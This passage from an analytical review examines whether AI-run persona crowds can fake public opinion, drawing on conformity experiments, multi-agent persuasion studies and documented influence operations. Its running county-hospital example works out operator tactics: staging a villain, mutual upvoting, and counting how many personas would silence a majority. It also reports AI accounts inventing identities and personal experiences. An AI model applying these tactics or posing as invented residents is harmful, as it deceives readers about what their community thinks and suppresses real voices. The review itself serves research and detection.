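These results suggest that a quarrel among supporters is safer for the operator than Asch's results alone would imply. Residents who want to keep the old hospitals gain no ally when personas argue about whether spring or autumn is better, or when one wants both hospitals bulldozed tomorrow. They would gain an ally if the operator added a villain who defends the old hospitals, and making that persona rude or foolish might not prevent this.

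### When each effect is likely

Research on two-sided messages and research on dissent therefore imply a tradeoff for an operator. Voicing the real objection and answering it makes a message slightly more persuasive, but it also shows people who share the objection that they are not alone.

The effect of visible disagreement depends heavily on what readers already think. Asch's students could see the right answer but had to decide whether to contradict the group. Residents who oppose the closures but hesitate to say so are in a similar position, so a dissenter should help them most. Residents with no opinion have no view to withhold, so an objection followed by a good answer is more likely to affect them as it would in a two-sided message.

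Asch's students answered aloud in front of the group, and some went along with the majority to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. A dissenter relieves that kind of pressure. Someone silently reading a thread feels less of it, so a staged dissenter may relieve less pressure there, at least until the reader thinks about posting a reply or speaking at a public meeting.

Having personas argue only about minor points probably works best for an operator when readers know little about the issue and nobody else is posting. Residents who know that their neighbors want to keep the old hospitals may notice that no one in the thread argues for keeping them. One real comment doing so would also give others who want to keep the hospitals the ally that the operator had left out.

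## Experiments with fake crowds and AI crowds

A resident who reads the forty hospital replies might conclude that most of the county supports the plan. The resident might also come to support it, or decide not to post an objection. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, someone can go quiet without changing their mind. An experiment that measures only one outcome is weak evidence about the other two. Most experiments with fake or AI crowds concentrate on people's own opinions.

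### Forged comments and false votes

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested comments modeled on Russian astroturfing. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against pro-Kremlin disinformation, the researchers invented Facebook teasers for news stories from a reliable outlet. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 American election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Each teaser came with two comments from supposed readers who doubted that Russia was involved or, for the Syria story, that the Syrian government was.

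The comments changed participants' opinions and made them less certain. But two comments are too few to represent a crowd, and they also gave readers reasons to doubt the official account. Readers may have responded to those reasons rather than to any impression that the public shared the doubts. The results also concern participants' own beliefs, not what they thought other people believed.

The researchers also tested three kinds of advance warning. The first only told people that someone might try to manipulate them, the second added rebuttals of arguments that the forged comments did not use, and the third rebutted the exact arguments in the comments. Only the third gave much protection, and that was gone after two weeks. Going by that result, a banner about fake comments on the county's page would do little, and rebutting claims about infection control wouldn't protect readers from invented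 stories about nine-hour waits. EU vs Disinfo has some stake in the finding, since the researchers used its material to write the comments.

False votes contain no argument, so they are a cleaner test of the effect of apparent popularity. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a working news site where users rated one another's comments. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, so they could separate the effect of a comment's score from the effect of its quality.

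One false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely. If five in a hundred readers would normally have upvoted a comment, between six and seven would do so after the false upvote. The advantage accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

An operator could therefore gain more by having the hospital supporters upvote one another than by having them downvote the resident who worries about ambulances. However, the researchers changed ratings only slightly, and users might not correct forty false downvotes as readily as one. It's also unclear whether readers gave the extra upvotes because they liked the comments more or because they were readier to click once someone else had. Since voting is a public act, the experiment is better evidence of what people are willing to express than of what they believe.

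### One AI agent or several

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), about 90 adults discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent presented them all or several took turns. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

When people disagreed with the agents, those who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away. The same arguments were therefore more persuasive when spread over several speakers, as Harkins and Petty had found with human speakers. But five agents did not move people significantly more than one did.

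Participants' answers to open questions suggest why numbers mattered:

| Participants who said that | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing agents had changed their opinion at least somewhat | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| They felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Opposing agents' arguments were accurate and convincing | 32% | 27% | 36% |

Participants felt more pressure as the number of agents rose, but they did not find the arguments more convincing. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The groups were small, so 20% of the five-agent group is six people. Two participants in the three-agent group recalled that the program hosting the discussion pointed out that the other agents all agreed, which comment threads don't usually do.

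Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of one system, so their agreement adds pressure but no evidence. That would be a sensible way to treat voices with a common source, but it would limit what the experiment can reveal about synthetic crowds, because the researchers told participants they were talking to AI, which the operator of a synthetic crowd hides. *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 paper on advice from several AIs, explains results of this kind differently, suggesting that people may care more about fitting in than about being correct on social issues with no right answer.

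The researchers attribute the weaker result with five agents to people defending their independence when so many unanimously opposed them. With about 30 people in each group, chance could also explain it. The difference between one agent and three was significant for video games but not for self-driving cars. The five-agent group was also nearly seven years younger on average than the others.

When the agents agreed with the participant, five agents made opinions more extreme than three did. A crowd may therefore make supporters' views more extreme even when it fails to win over opponents. Song and colleagues asked participants what they thought about self-driving cars, but not how many other people they thought would agree, so the study doesn't test whether several agents make a view look popular.

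### When the agents disagree

All of Song's agents took the same side. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied whether the agents did so, in an experiment with 127 people from Britain and the United States. Each participant joined a group chat with three AI agents and reported their opinion and confidence several times during the chat.

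In the "majority" condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the "minority" condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed. The "diffusion" condition began the same way, but the two agents who had agreed then switched to the opponent's side one after the other.

Unanimous opposition changed opinions on factual claims the fastest and the most, while a single opponent changed them the slowest and the least. Confidence also rose quickly when the agents were unanimous. In the diffusion condition it rose later but lasted, and by the end it was clearly higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee suggest that people can mistake growing agreement for growing evidence. The differences were smaller and less consistent for policy preferences, which matters for the hospital plan because much of the dispute is about what residents value.

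The size of these changes includes movement in both directions. Some participants hardened their original views, so the size doesn't show that everyone followed the agents. When the analysis took direction into account, the difference between the majority and diffusion conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing staged debate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement. In the minority condition, the agents disagreed more with each other and fewer of them opposed the participant, so either difference could explain why people changed less. A direct test would have three agents take the same side in both versions and argue over a minor point in only one.

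Participants' written comments afterward are more informative about how a synthetic crowd might fail. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it. Some dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and saw the lone dissenter as more independent. These comments support the idea that varied voices prevent suspicion, but they are people's own explanations, and the researchers did not vary the agents' tone separately.

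A staged change of mind also has risks. Unexplained switches made some participants in the diffusion condition suspect orchestration, though others became more confident. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a 2025 study of persuasive dialogue, had a persuader try to convince a participant and a second AI agent together. Participants tended to follow when the second agent was persuaded. An operator staging a hospital opponent's public change of mind would probably do better to include a believable reason.

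### AI accounts in feeds and groups

Researchers can also build a whole social network around a participant. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, a 2026 experiment, recruited people to test an app called Spark Social. The participants believed the accounts in their feeds belonged to other users, but AI ran them all. The experiment studied platform design, but the method would also work for testing a synthetic crowd under realistic conditions.

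Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, studied how a debate looks to someone reading it. Each of 122 participants spent ten minutes alone on a simulated platform where 30 AI accounts had discussed universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In one version the accounts expressed extreme views and argued fiercely, and in the other they were moderate and admitted uncertainty. The researchers also varied whether the posts were split evenly between the two sides or 70% came from one side.

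Participants who saw the fierce version found the debate more emotional and more about group identity, and saw less uncertainty expressed. AI accounts can therefore change what kind of debate readers think is taking place. But the accounts' positions and tone changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Every feed also contained both supporters and opponents, so the experiment didn't test a lively argument with one side missing, like the one in the hospital thread.

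Experiments that mix people and AI agents are at an earlier stage. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, a preliminary study from 2026, arranged participants in five-by-five grids and had them choose and revise statements on a polarizing topic over eight rounds. Grids that were half human and half AI ended less polarized than all-human or all-AI grids. This suggests that AI participants can bring a group's views closer together, but it doesn't show whether people would also move toward a position that an operator wanted to promote.

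*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, another 2026 study, varied the AI share of a group from zero to 75%. The 127 participants, recruited from Chinese universities, had to agree on descriptions rather than political positions. Only six people were in the groups with the highest AI share, so that condition provides little evidence of how people behave when AI accounts greatly outnumber them.

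*AI-human hybrid conversations* describes an experiment from November 2026 with conditions closer to those in question here. It compares discussions with no AI, with generic agents and with agents that have personas. Participants then say whether they think any of the others were AI, which could show whether personas help agents pass as people. However, the topic is Thanksgiving memories and traditions, so the experiment can't test whether participants notice that a position has been excluded from a debate.

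### A covert experiment with single accounts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum from which Olejnik took his threads, without telling its users. Moderators later released the comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed them in *How Far Did They Go?*. They report 34 accounts, though the archive contains 33. Users objected to being deceived and profiled, and Reddit banned the accounts.

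For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, and another model picked the winner in a tournament. Some replies also drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which the software guessed from the user's earlier posts.

The AI accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, in 43% of their comments and appealed to personal experience, which they don't have, in 65%. They made some concession or found common ground in 73% of comments and challenged the other person in 93%, so most comments did both. The AI comments were more adversarial than human replies on the forum, and they relied more on outside sources and less on experience.

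A synthetic crowd can use the same techniques. The retired nurse claims authority from a career she never had, and the man who complains about his mother's wait claims it from an invented family. But Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the accounts wrote and did not measure how much each technique persuaded people. The accounts did receive some "deltas", which the forum's users award to someone who changes their mind, but people come to that forum expecting to reconsider their views.

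The experiment also did not simulate a crowd. Its 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so readers nearly always saw a single AI account among real people. The accounts therefore could not make a view look popular by agreeing with one another.

Other evidence that AI persuades people has the same limitation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100 and then discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers offered some of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus based on how well they did against the AI. The AI was told to supply information, and it outperformed even the humans who were offered these incentives.

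A single account persuades through what it writes. A crowd may also persuade through the social pressure of many people seeming to agree, but it can arouse suspicions of coordination that one account would not. The effect of forty personas is therefore not forty times the effect of one, and may even be in the opposite direction. In Song's experiment, people moved slightly away from the view of a single opposing agent but toward the view of three agents who made the same arguments. An account can also persuade a reader without changing the reader's estimate of how many others agree.

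### The same influence in a helpful bot

An AI account in a network can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, saw three responses to it and could then change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, but in the treatment group one came from a bot that knew whether the statement was true, consulted news articles and adapted its style to the reader.

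On a five-point scale, beliefs moved 0.35 points toward the truth in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. The bot also affected whom people followed. After each of the three rounds, participants chose three accounts to follow, and 70% of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. Even excluding the bot, the people they followed had more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed.

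The bot remained influential even though the researchers had told everyone in advance that they might meet a bot, and 51% of the treatment group thought they had. The method doesn't require the bot to tell the truth, and Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious version could spread misinformation. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and false claims may be harder to support with news articles. The experiment used only one bot per participant, so it shows the influence of a well-informed account rather than of a crowd.

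A bot can also add positions that a discussion lacks, which is the opposite of what the hospital operator does. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports two experiments from 2025 in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes, and a bot added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. The bot widened the range of arguments even when it was openly an AI, so the effect did not depend on deception.

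### Students who ran the bots

Most of these experiments had people read posts. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes an Australian contest, Capture the Narrative, that made students the operators. Over four weeks, 108 teams from 18 universities tried to influence a presidential election in an invented country. Each team worked for one of two candidates and could run up to 40 bots on a simulated social network. The voters were 4,000 AI characters, each with its own age, job and political opinions.

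The bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform. Even if every team had used all 40 bots, that would be about 58 posts per bot per day. In a survey before the contest, some students had described subtler plans to create an illusion of consensus, or to invent extremists, like the villains on Savushkina Street, who would make the other side look unreasonable. Afterward, seven students said they had turned to spamming because the scoring rewarded volume.

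The contest therefore shows how incentives can lead operators to inflate a movement's apparent size instead of staging a debate. It doesn't show that either method works. When a voter changed its opinion, every team whose posts it had recently read received credit, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which posts had an effect.

Vassar and colleagues also asked students whether they could tell rival bots from the organizers' characters. Of the 69 who answered, 27% admitted difficulty, 32% were neutral, and 40% thought they could tell the difference. They combine the first two groups to claim that 59% could not, which overstates the result. The answers measure only confidence, since nobody tested whether the students were right. AI controlled both kinds of account, so the answers also don't show whether people can tell an AI persona from a real person.

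Language models played the audience in the contest, as they did in the Southern California simulation, so it didn't measure any human voter's opinion. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, a 2026 study that also simulates its participants, presents its results only as hypotheses for experiments with humans.

Students reported less guilt, regret and shame about spreading misinformation after the contest than before it, but they were no more confident about spotting bots. Practice at running a fake crowd may have made them more comfortable with the idea. However, there was no comparison group, and only 83 students completed the second survey, compared with 256 for the first.

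### Whether people speak up

Evidence about silence is the thinnest of the three. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying it by measuring psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak openly in a group without embarrassment or punishment. In the experiment, 905 people joined three-person text chats to rank survival equipment, discuss an ethical dilemma or write a story. The researchers put one or two AI agents in some groups without telling participants that this was possible.

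The participants had trouble recognizing the agents but still responded to their manner. Contrarian agents, who questioned and challenged the others, lowered psychological safety and discussion quality. Supportive agents improved discussion quality without affecting safety. A rude AI persona opposing the hospital might therefore make real residents less willing to join in, whichever side they are on.

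This seems to conflict with Asch's finding that a dissenter frees other people to disagree. But Asch's dissenters disagreed with a majority that the participant also doubted, while a contrarian teammate could challenge anything the participant wrote. A staged villain could encourage residents who share its objection and also make the thread unpleasant for everyone.

People can feel less safe without falling silent. Yan and colleagues also excluded 67 people who had sent fewer than five messages and whose messages were very short. This is a reasonable way to remove inattentive participants, but it may also have removed some whom the discussion had silenced.

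A better design would record both what people say in public and what they think in private. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes such a procedure in its human comparison group. A participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. The participant answered aloud after four of them and then wrote an answer on an individual form. Someone who agreed aloud but disagreed on the form would have gone along with the group without believing its answer. Researchers could apply the same procedure to a comment thread by comparing what residents posted with what they wrote in a confidential survey.

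Worries about silencing mostly rest on a theory called the spiral of silence. In this theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and leads more of them to keep quiet. Ross and colleagues (2019) simulated this process and found that a small share of bots could silence a majority. The result depends on assuming that people judge public opinion from the voices around them, that they fall silent when too few of those voices agree, and that bots never fall silent.

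A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that 1,000 residents all comment on the hospital plan, and that each keeps commenting only if at least half of the voices in the thread agree. If M residents want to keep the old hospitals and an operator adds B personas who support the plan, the opponents fall silent when M is less than half of 1,000 + B. The operator therefore needs more than 2M − 1,000 personas:

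| Residents who want to keep the hospitals | Personas needed to silence them | Personas' share of all voices |
|---|---|---|
| 510 | 21 | 2% |
| 550 | 101 | 9% |
| 600 | 201 | 17% |

A few personas can silence a majority only when opinion is almost evenly divided. The number needed also depends on how many residents comment. If 50 people take part, 26 against the plan and 24 for it, three personas are enough. This is one reason a local thread would be easier to tip than a national debate.

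The rule about when people fall silent matters even more. If one resident in ten comments regardless of what others think, 51 of the 510 opponents remain in the thread, and readers can see that opposition exists. Residents may also learn what their neighbors think by talking to them. If people need only one ally to speak up, as some of the conformity experiments suggest, no number of personas will silence the opponents as long as a few residents keep posting their objections.

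## Known operations, the sides they voiced and the people they reached

To stage a bounded debate, an operator must plan for its accounts to disagree where the same readers can see them and to leave out a position that real people hold. Investigators have described at least four recent operations whose accounts voiced more than one view, but none clearly meets all of these conditions.

### Comments for and against

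In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin used to write social media comments in bulk. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), a "main" account typically commented first and other accounts in the network replied, as if the comment had attracted real interest. In one set of comments, some praised the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and others criticized it.

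These comments covered both main positions, so they don't show bounded diversity. It's also unclear whether the praise and the criticism appeared under the same posts. In one TikTok example, the network wrote the channel's name, the subtitles and every visible comment on a video titled "Shutting down #USAID is just the #BEGINNING!"

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's longer report on the case, notes that some comments supporting the closure called it necessary because US tariffs had caused economic hardship. This comes closer to a bounded debate, because readers could argue about the closure while accepting that the tariffs had done harm, much as Chomsky's hawks and doves shared an assumption about Vietnam. But only some of the comments on one side made this link, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that the operators planned a debate around it.

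The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, which is unusually direct evidence of what they were trying to do. The review covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, including logging in to each account and checking its activity. OpenAI's description of the review doesn't mention making the accounts disagree.

Much of the network's other work inflated the apparent number of critics. It wrote dozens of comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. Accounts linked to the network also posted a TikTok video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the network had generated about her, and the video displayed 199. OpenAI infers that AI wrote most of the displayed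 comments, which is likely, although the totals alone don't show how many of the 220 were posted under the video.

An Israeli company ran a larger two-sided operation in 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on Chinese models that anyone can download. One Israeli group was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the longer text reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a US security official said that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms and discussed the coming Israeli elections. Some of their content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposed him.

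IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave the *Times* a different account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said the firm bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to AI agents. He called this "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and denied that the firm runs influence campaigns.

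Posting on both sides is consistent with either testing software or selling influence. A firm testing its software might cover both sides to avoid tilting the election, while a firm selling influence might do so to provoke replies or to show that its system could serve any client. Sellek said that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, which doesn't settle the matter. Even if the purpose was research, the accounts were on real platforms before an election, and their readers had not agreed to take part. Supporters and opponents of a prime minister are also not members of one movement, and neither news report describes the accounts arguing with one another.

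The *Times* report also comes closest to a public example of the autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues had mostly forecast. Officials said that hundreds of agents had opened accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages with little human involvement. But the officials spoke anonymously, and people who knew about the campaigns called them crude. If Sellek is right that IntelEye bought its accounts, its agents did not open them, which is one of the hardest parts of the work.

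### Opposite versions for different readers

LKM, the French advertising agency behind the 70 fake news sites, used Claude to rewrite the same source story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, according to Anthropic. It also added political angles to stories that had none. Anthropic found no consistent ideology and concluded that the network's position depended on who was paying.

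The network was segmenting its audience more than staging a debate. Each site's readers saw one version of a story, signed by an invented journalist at what looked like an independent local newsroom, and had no reason to look for the opposite version elsewhere. Anthropic describes the network's commenting accounts as amplifying its content in coordinated clusters, not arguing about it.

The network mostly took one side on the Democratic Republic of Congo, the one subject where Anthropic saw signs of a customer. Its 318 articles about the country, just under 4% of its known output, typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. On September 11, 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another. Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the Congo articles.

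Some of the contradictory articles may have been filler. LKM designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and rewriting one story with two opposing slants is an easy way to get two articles.

### An accidental split

The pro-Trump reply network is the only one of the four whose accounts disagreed with one another as members of the same movement. NBC News reported in July 2025 that more than 400 accounts on X were using AI to send conservatives positive messages about the Trump administration, and that the messages had begun to contradict one another. The fullest study is *PromptPasta* (2025) by Alethea, a company that sells software for detecting such networks. "PromptPasta" is Alethea's name for text that a model varies slightly from post to post, unlike "copypasta", which accounts paste word for word.

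The accounts posted only replies, often within 5 to 15 minutes of the original post. Some introduced themselves with phrases such as "As a patriotic American" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account.

In May and June 2025, about 140 of the accounts called on the administration to release the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for signaling that it would. On July 7, the Justice Department announced that it would not release an Epstein "client list". Some accounts then defended the decision, while others harshly criticized Bondi and Trump. A separate cluster kept praising the press secretary for her transparency.

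Several details suggest that nobody planned this. Individual accounts contradicted themselves as well as one another, whereas an operator staging a debate would want each persona to keep to its side. One account both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Apparently no human was checking the posts either. The accounts used the hashtag #Trump2021 and misspelled the press secretary's name, and one posted what appeared to be a model's error message, which Alethea reproduced with Google's Gemini.

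Alethea attributes the split to the model drawing on trends in news and social media instead of following a fixed script. Its head of investigations, Shawn Eib, told NBC that the split "mimics the organic reaction" among Trump's supporters and that prominent influencers' posts may have shaped it. Tangermann quotes the interview in *AI Powering MAGA Botnet Confused by Trump's Connections to Epstein*.

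The operator could have produced the same result more simply by telling the model to respond warmly to conservative posts. The model would then have defended Bondi under posts by her defenders and attacked her under posts by her critics. This would also explain the praise and criticism of Maddow. Alethea did not test this explanation. If it is right, the replies under any one post would mostly have agreed with the post and with each other, and only someone comparing threads would have noticed the disagreement.

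In a later summary, Alethea wrote that the bots "started arguing with and amplifying rebuttals to one another". The 2025 study doesn't support this, since it found that the network replied only to posts from outside it. The study is more reliable because it is more detailed. But nobody has identified the operator, so a deliberate split remains possible.

| Operation | Views voiced | Could the same readers see both? | Was a debate planned? |
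|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | For and against closing USAID | Unclear | No sign of it |
| IntelEye | For and against Netanyahu | Possibly | No sign of it, and the firm says it was running tests |
| LKM | Opposite versions of the same story | Unlikely, since each version had its own audience | No, although the contradictions were deliberate |
| Pro-Trump reply network | For and against the administration over the Epstein files | Mainly by comparing threads | Probably not |

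There is therefore good evidence that single operators have posted on both sides of an issue, but not that they have deliberately staged a debate within set limits inside one movement. Burkhard still gives the clearest account of a deliberately staged argument, and in that argument the villain attacked the government outright.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that operators don't try it. Investigators often link accounts by their similar messages, and Alethea found that even small variations in wording made this network harder to detect. Accounts that also took different positions would be even harder to link.

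### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates an operation by whether its content moves between communities, between platforms and into other media. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it:

| Category | How far the content spreads | Rated by OpenAI | Rated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
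| 1 | One community on one platform | | The Kenyan tweets |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with little sign that real people pass it on | High Five (Philippines), VAGue Focus (likely China), Helgoland Bite (Russia) | LKM, the Malaysian platform, the Iranian opposition campaign |
| 3 | Real users on several platforms | Sneer Review, at the low end and only if its engagement was authentic | Three Iranian state-aligned operations (rated together), fake news in Bangladesh, a campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
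| 4 | Mainstream media | | A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures | | |
| 6 | Policy changes, violence or other concrete consequences | | |

None of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In June 2026, OpenAI also found no meaningful breakout by a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centers.

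The two companies don't seem to apply the scale quite the same way. OpenAI describes Category 3 as activity and engagement on several platforms. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation that rating because matching videos appeared on several channels and accounts, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. By OpenAI's description, that sounds more like Category 2. A one-category difference between different companies' reports may therefore mean little.

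Ratings can also change with new evidence. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation with an outlet called Newstop Africa in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI checked again in August 2025, the outlet's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets.

The scale suits false stories, which succeed by spreading, better than fake crowds. A fake crowd only needs the people who read a thread to mistake it for public opinion. The forty hospital personas could mislead every visitor to the county's page without leaving Category 1. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team also tracked the pro-Trump network, told NBC that the accounts weren't trying to get engagement. Tangermann quotes him as saying, "They're there to just be occasionally seen in those replies."

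For this kind of crowd, its share of the thread probably matters more than its category. In the operation OpenAI called High Five, a Philippine marketing company used ChatGPT to write short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and attacking his vice president. On Facebook, the company aimed to flood the comment sections. Its accounts posted several hundred comments under one news report, but the report received about 23,000 in all, so a reader would have had to scroll a long way to find many of the fake ones. A similar number of fake comments may have made up most of the discussion under the video about Baloch.

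### Followers, views and hostile moderators

Public figures for audience size are hard to interpret. The state-backed Iranian campaign in the *Times* report used accounts posing as ordinary Americans in major cities, which had nearly 80,000 followers, according to ChinaTechNews. That is a substantial audience if the followers were real and not shared among many accounts. However, followers can come with a stolen account. An account in VAGue Focus had 17,000 followers, but it was opened in 2014 under another name and then didn't post for almost a decade, which OpenAI considers typical of a hijacked account.

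Views are a closer measure of a fake crowd's reach. The Bot Blocker project studied a larger version of the pro-Trump network, with more than 1,360 accounts. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views over ten months. The replies are probably the network's own posts, and if so, each got about 38 views on average. Nearly half of the posts drew likes or comments, though some of these could have come from other fake accounts.

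Thirty-eight views could be most of the audience for a small thread, but almost none of the audience for a national argument. The total also doesn't show how many people saw the posts. A few thousand people who saw replies every day might have noticed a crowd, but a million who each saw four or five over ten months would hardly have noticed one.

Real communities sometimes reject the personas. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 Telegram accounts that posted pro-Russian comments while posing as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border and Arab immigrants to the United States. In December 2024, a channel about Latin American migration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. Within minutes, the network had posted 28 replies that treated the stunt as evidence of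 the US government's misplaced priorities, and some brought up Ukraine. The accounts also left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and American immigration policy under an advertisement for a skincare product.

Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts or banned accounts. The personas had different backgrounds, but they failed at the simpler task of responding to the posts they commented on. One persona, a border resident, wrote angrily about Ukraine under a video of the Grinch. Distinct voices may help prevent suspicion, as the experiments suggest, but they can't do much when comments are this far off topic.

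*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Graphika, which sells analysis of online networks, examined well-documented campaigns including CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, and Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. It found that AI had helped the campaigns produce more content faster, but the quality remained low and, judging by engagement, they still reached few real users. Newer models write better than those available to most of these campaigns, so the finding about quality may not last. The finding about audiences depends less on the model, since good writing doesn't attract readers by itself.

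Engagement can also understate how many people an operation reached. CopyCop's posts received minimal engagement, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, considered the operation's visibility very high. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but little organic engagement. Either many of those views were fake or many people watched without reacting.

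OpenAI reported in 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create fake journalists, and Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media* looks at one of them. A fake journalist who gets an article into an established outlet reaches its readers without the operator having to build an audience. But the article is still only one voice, even with the outlet's credibility behind it, so it gives readers little sense of how many people agree.

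The ease of generating text with AI hasn't clearly led to more posting, either. Two Six Technologies, another company that sells analysis of influence operations, reports that inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, with no major increase. The company concludes that operators were not widely using AI agents to create accounts, either because they lacked the skills or because X was well enough protected.

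This figure comes from a vendor and covers only the accounts it identified as fake on one platform. If AI helped some accounts pass as real, the count would exclude them and the activity would seem to decline. The figure is still useful evidence against the assumption that operators will produce as much as the technology allows.

### Effects on opinion

Evidence of reach doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The best field study of whether people did predates AI personas. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Twitter campaign run during the 2016 American election by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind the Savushkina Street office. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users in two waves before the election and identified the Russian posts that could have appeared in those users' timelines.

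One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, many of whom presumably already agreed with much of what they saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average user was exposed to about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting behavior.

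The result is good evidence against large effects on the typical user, but small effects could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. The most exposed 1 percent of 1,500 people is 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about those who saw the most posts. It covered Twitter but not Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active, and it did not assess the Russian hacking and release of Democratic emails. Because the researchers could not assign exposure at random, other differences between people who saw many posts and those who saw few could have hidden an effect or produced a false one.

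Eady and colleagues also did not measure either impression that a synthetic crowd is supposed to create. They did not ask participants how many people seemed to agree with the posts, or how freely those people seemed to have argued. A participant could have kept the same opinions and voted as planned, but come away believing that far more Americans held extreme views.

Field evidence on faked size therefore mainly shows that operators have filled threads with fake supporters and that some people have seen them. Whether those people changed their estimates of public support still has to be inferred from laboratory studies. There is little field evidence that operators have even produced staged debates.

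### Missing operations and unreliable numbers

Investigators can only rate the operations they find, and the crudest are the easiest to find. In a hypothetical set of 100 operations, 80 are crude and 20 are convincing. If investigators caught half of the crude ones and a tenth of the convincing ones, they would find 40 crude operations and two convincing ones. Fewer than 5% of the known cases would be convincing, compared with 20% of all cases.

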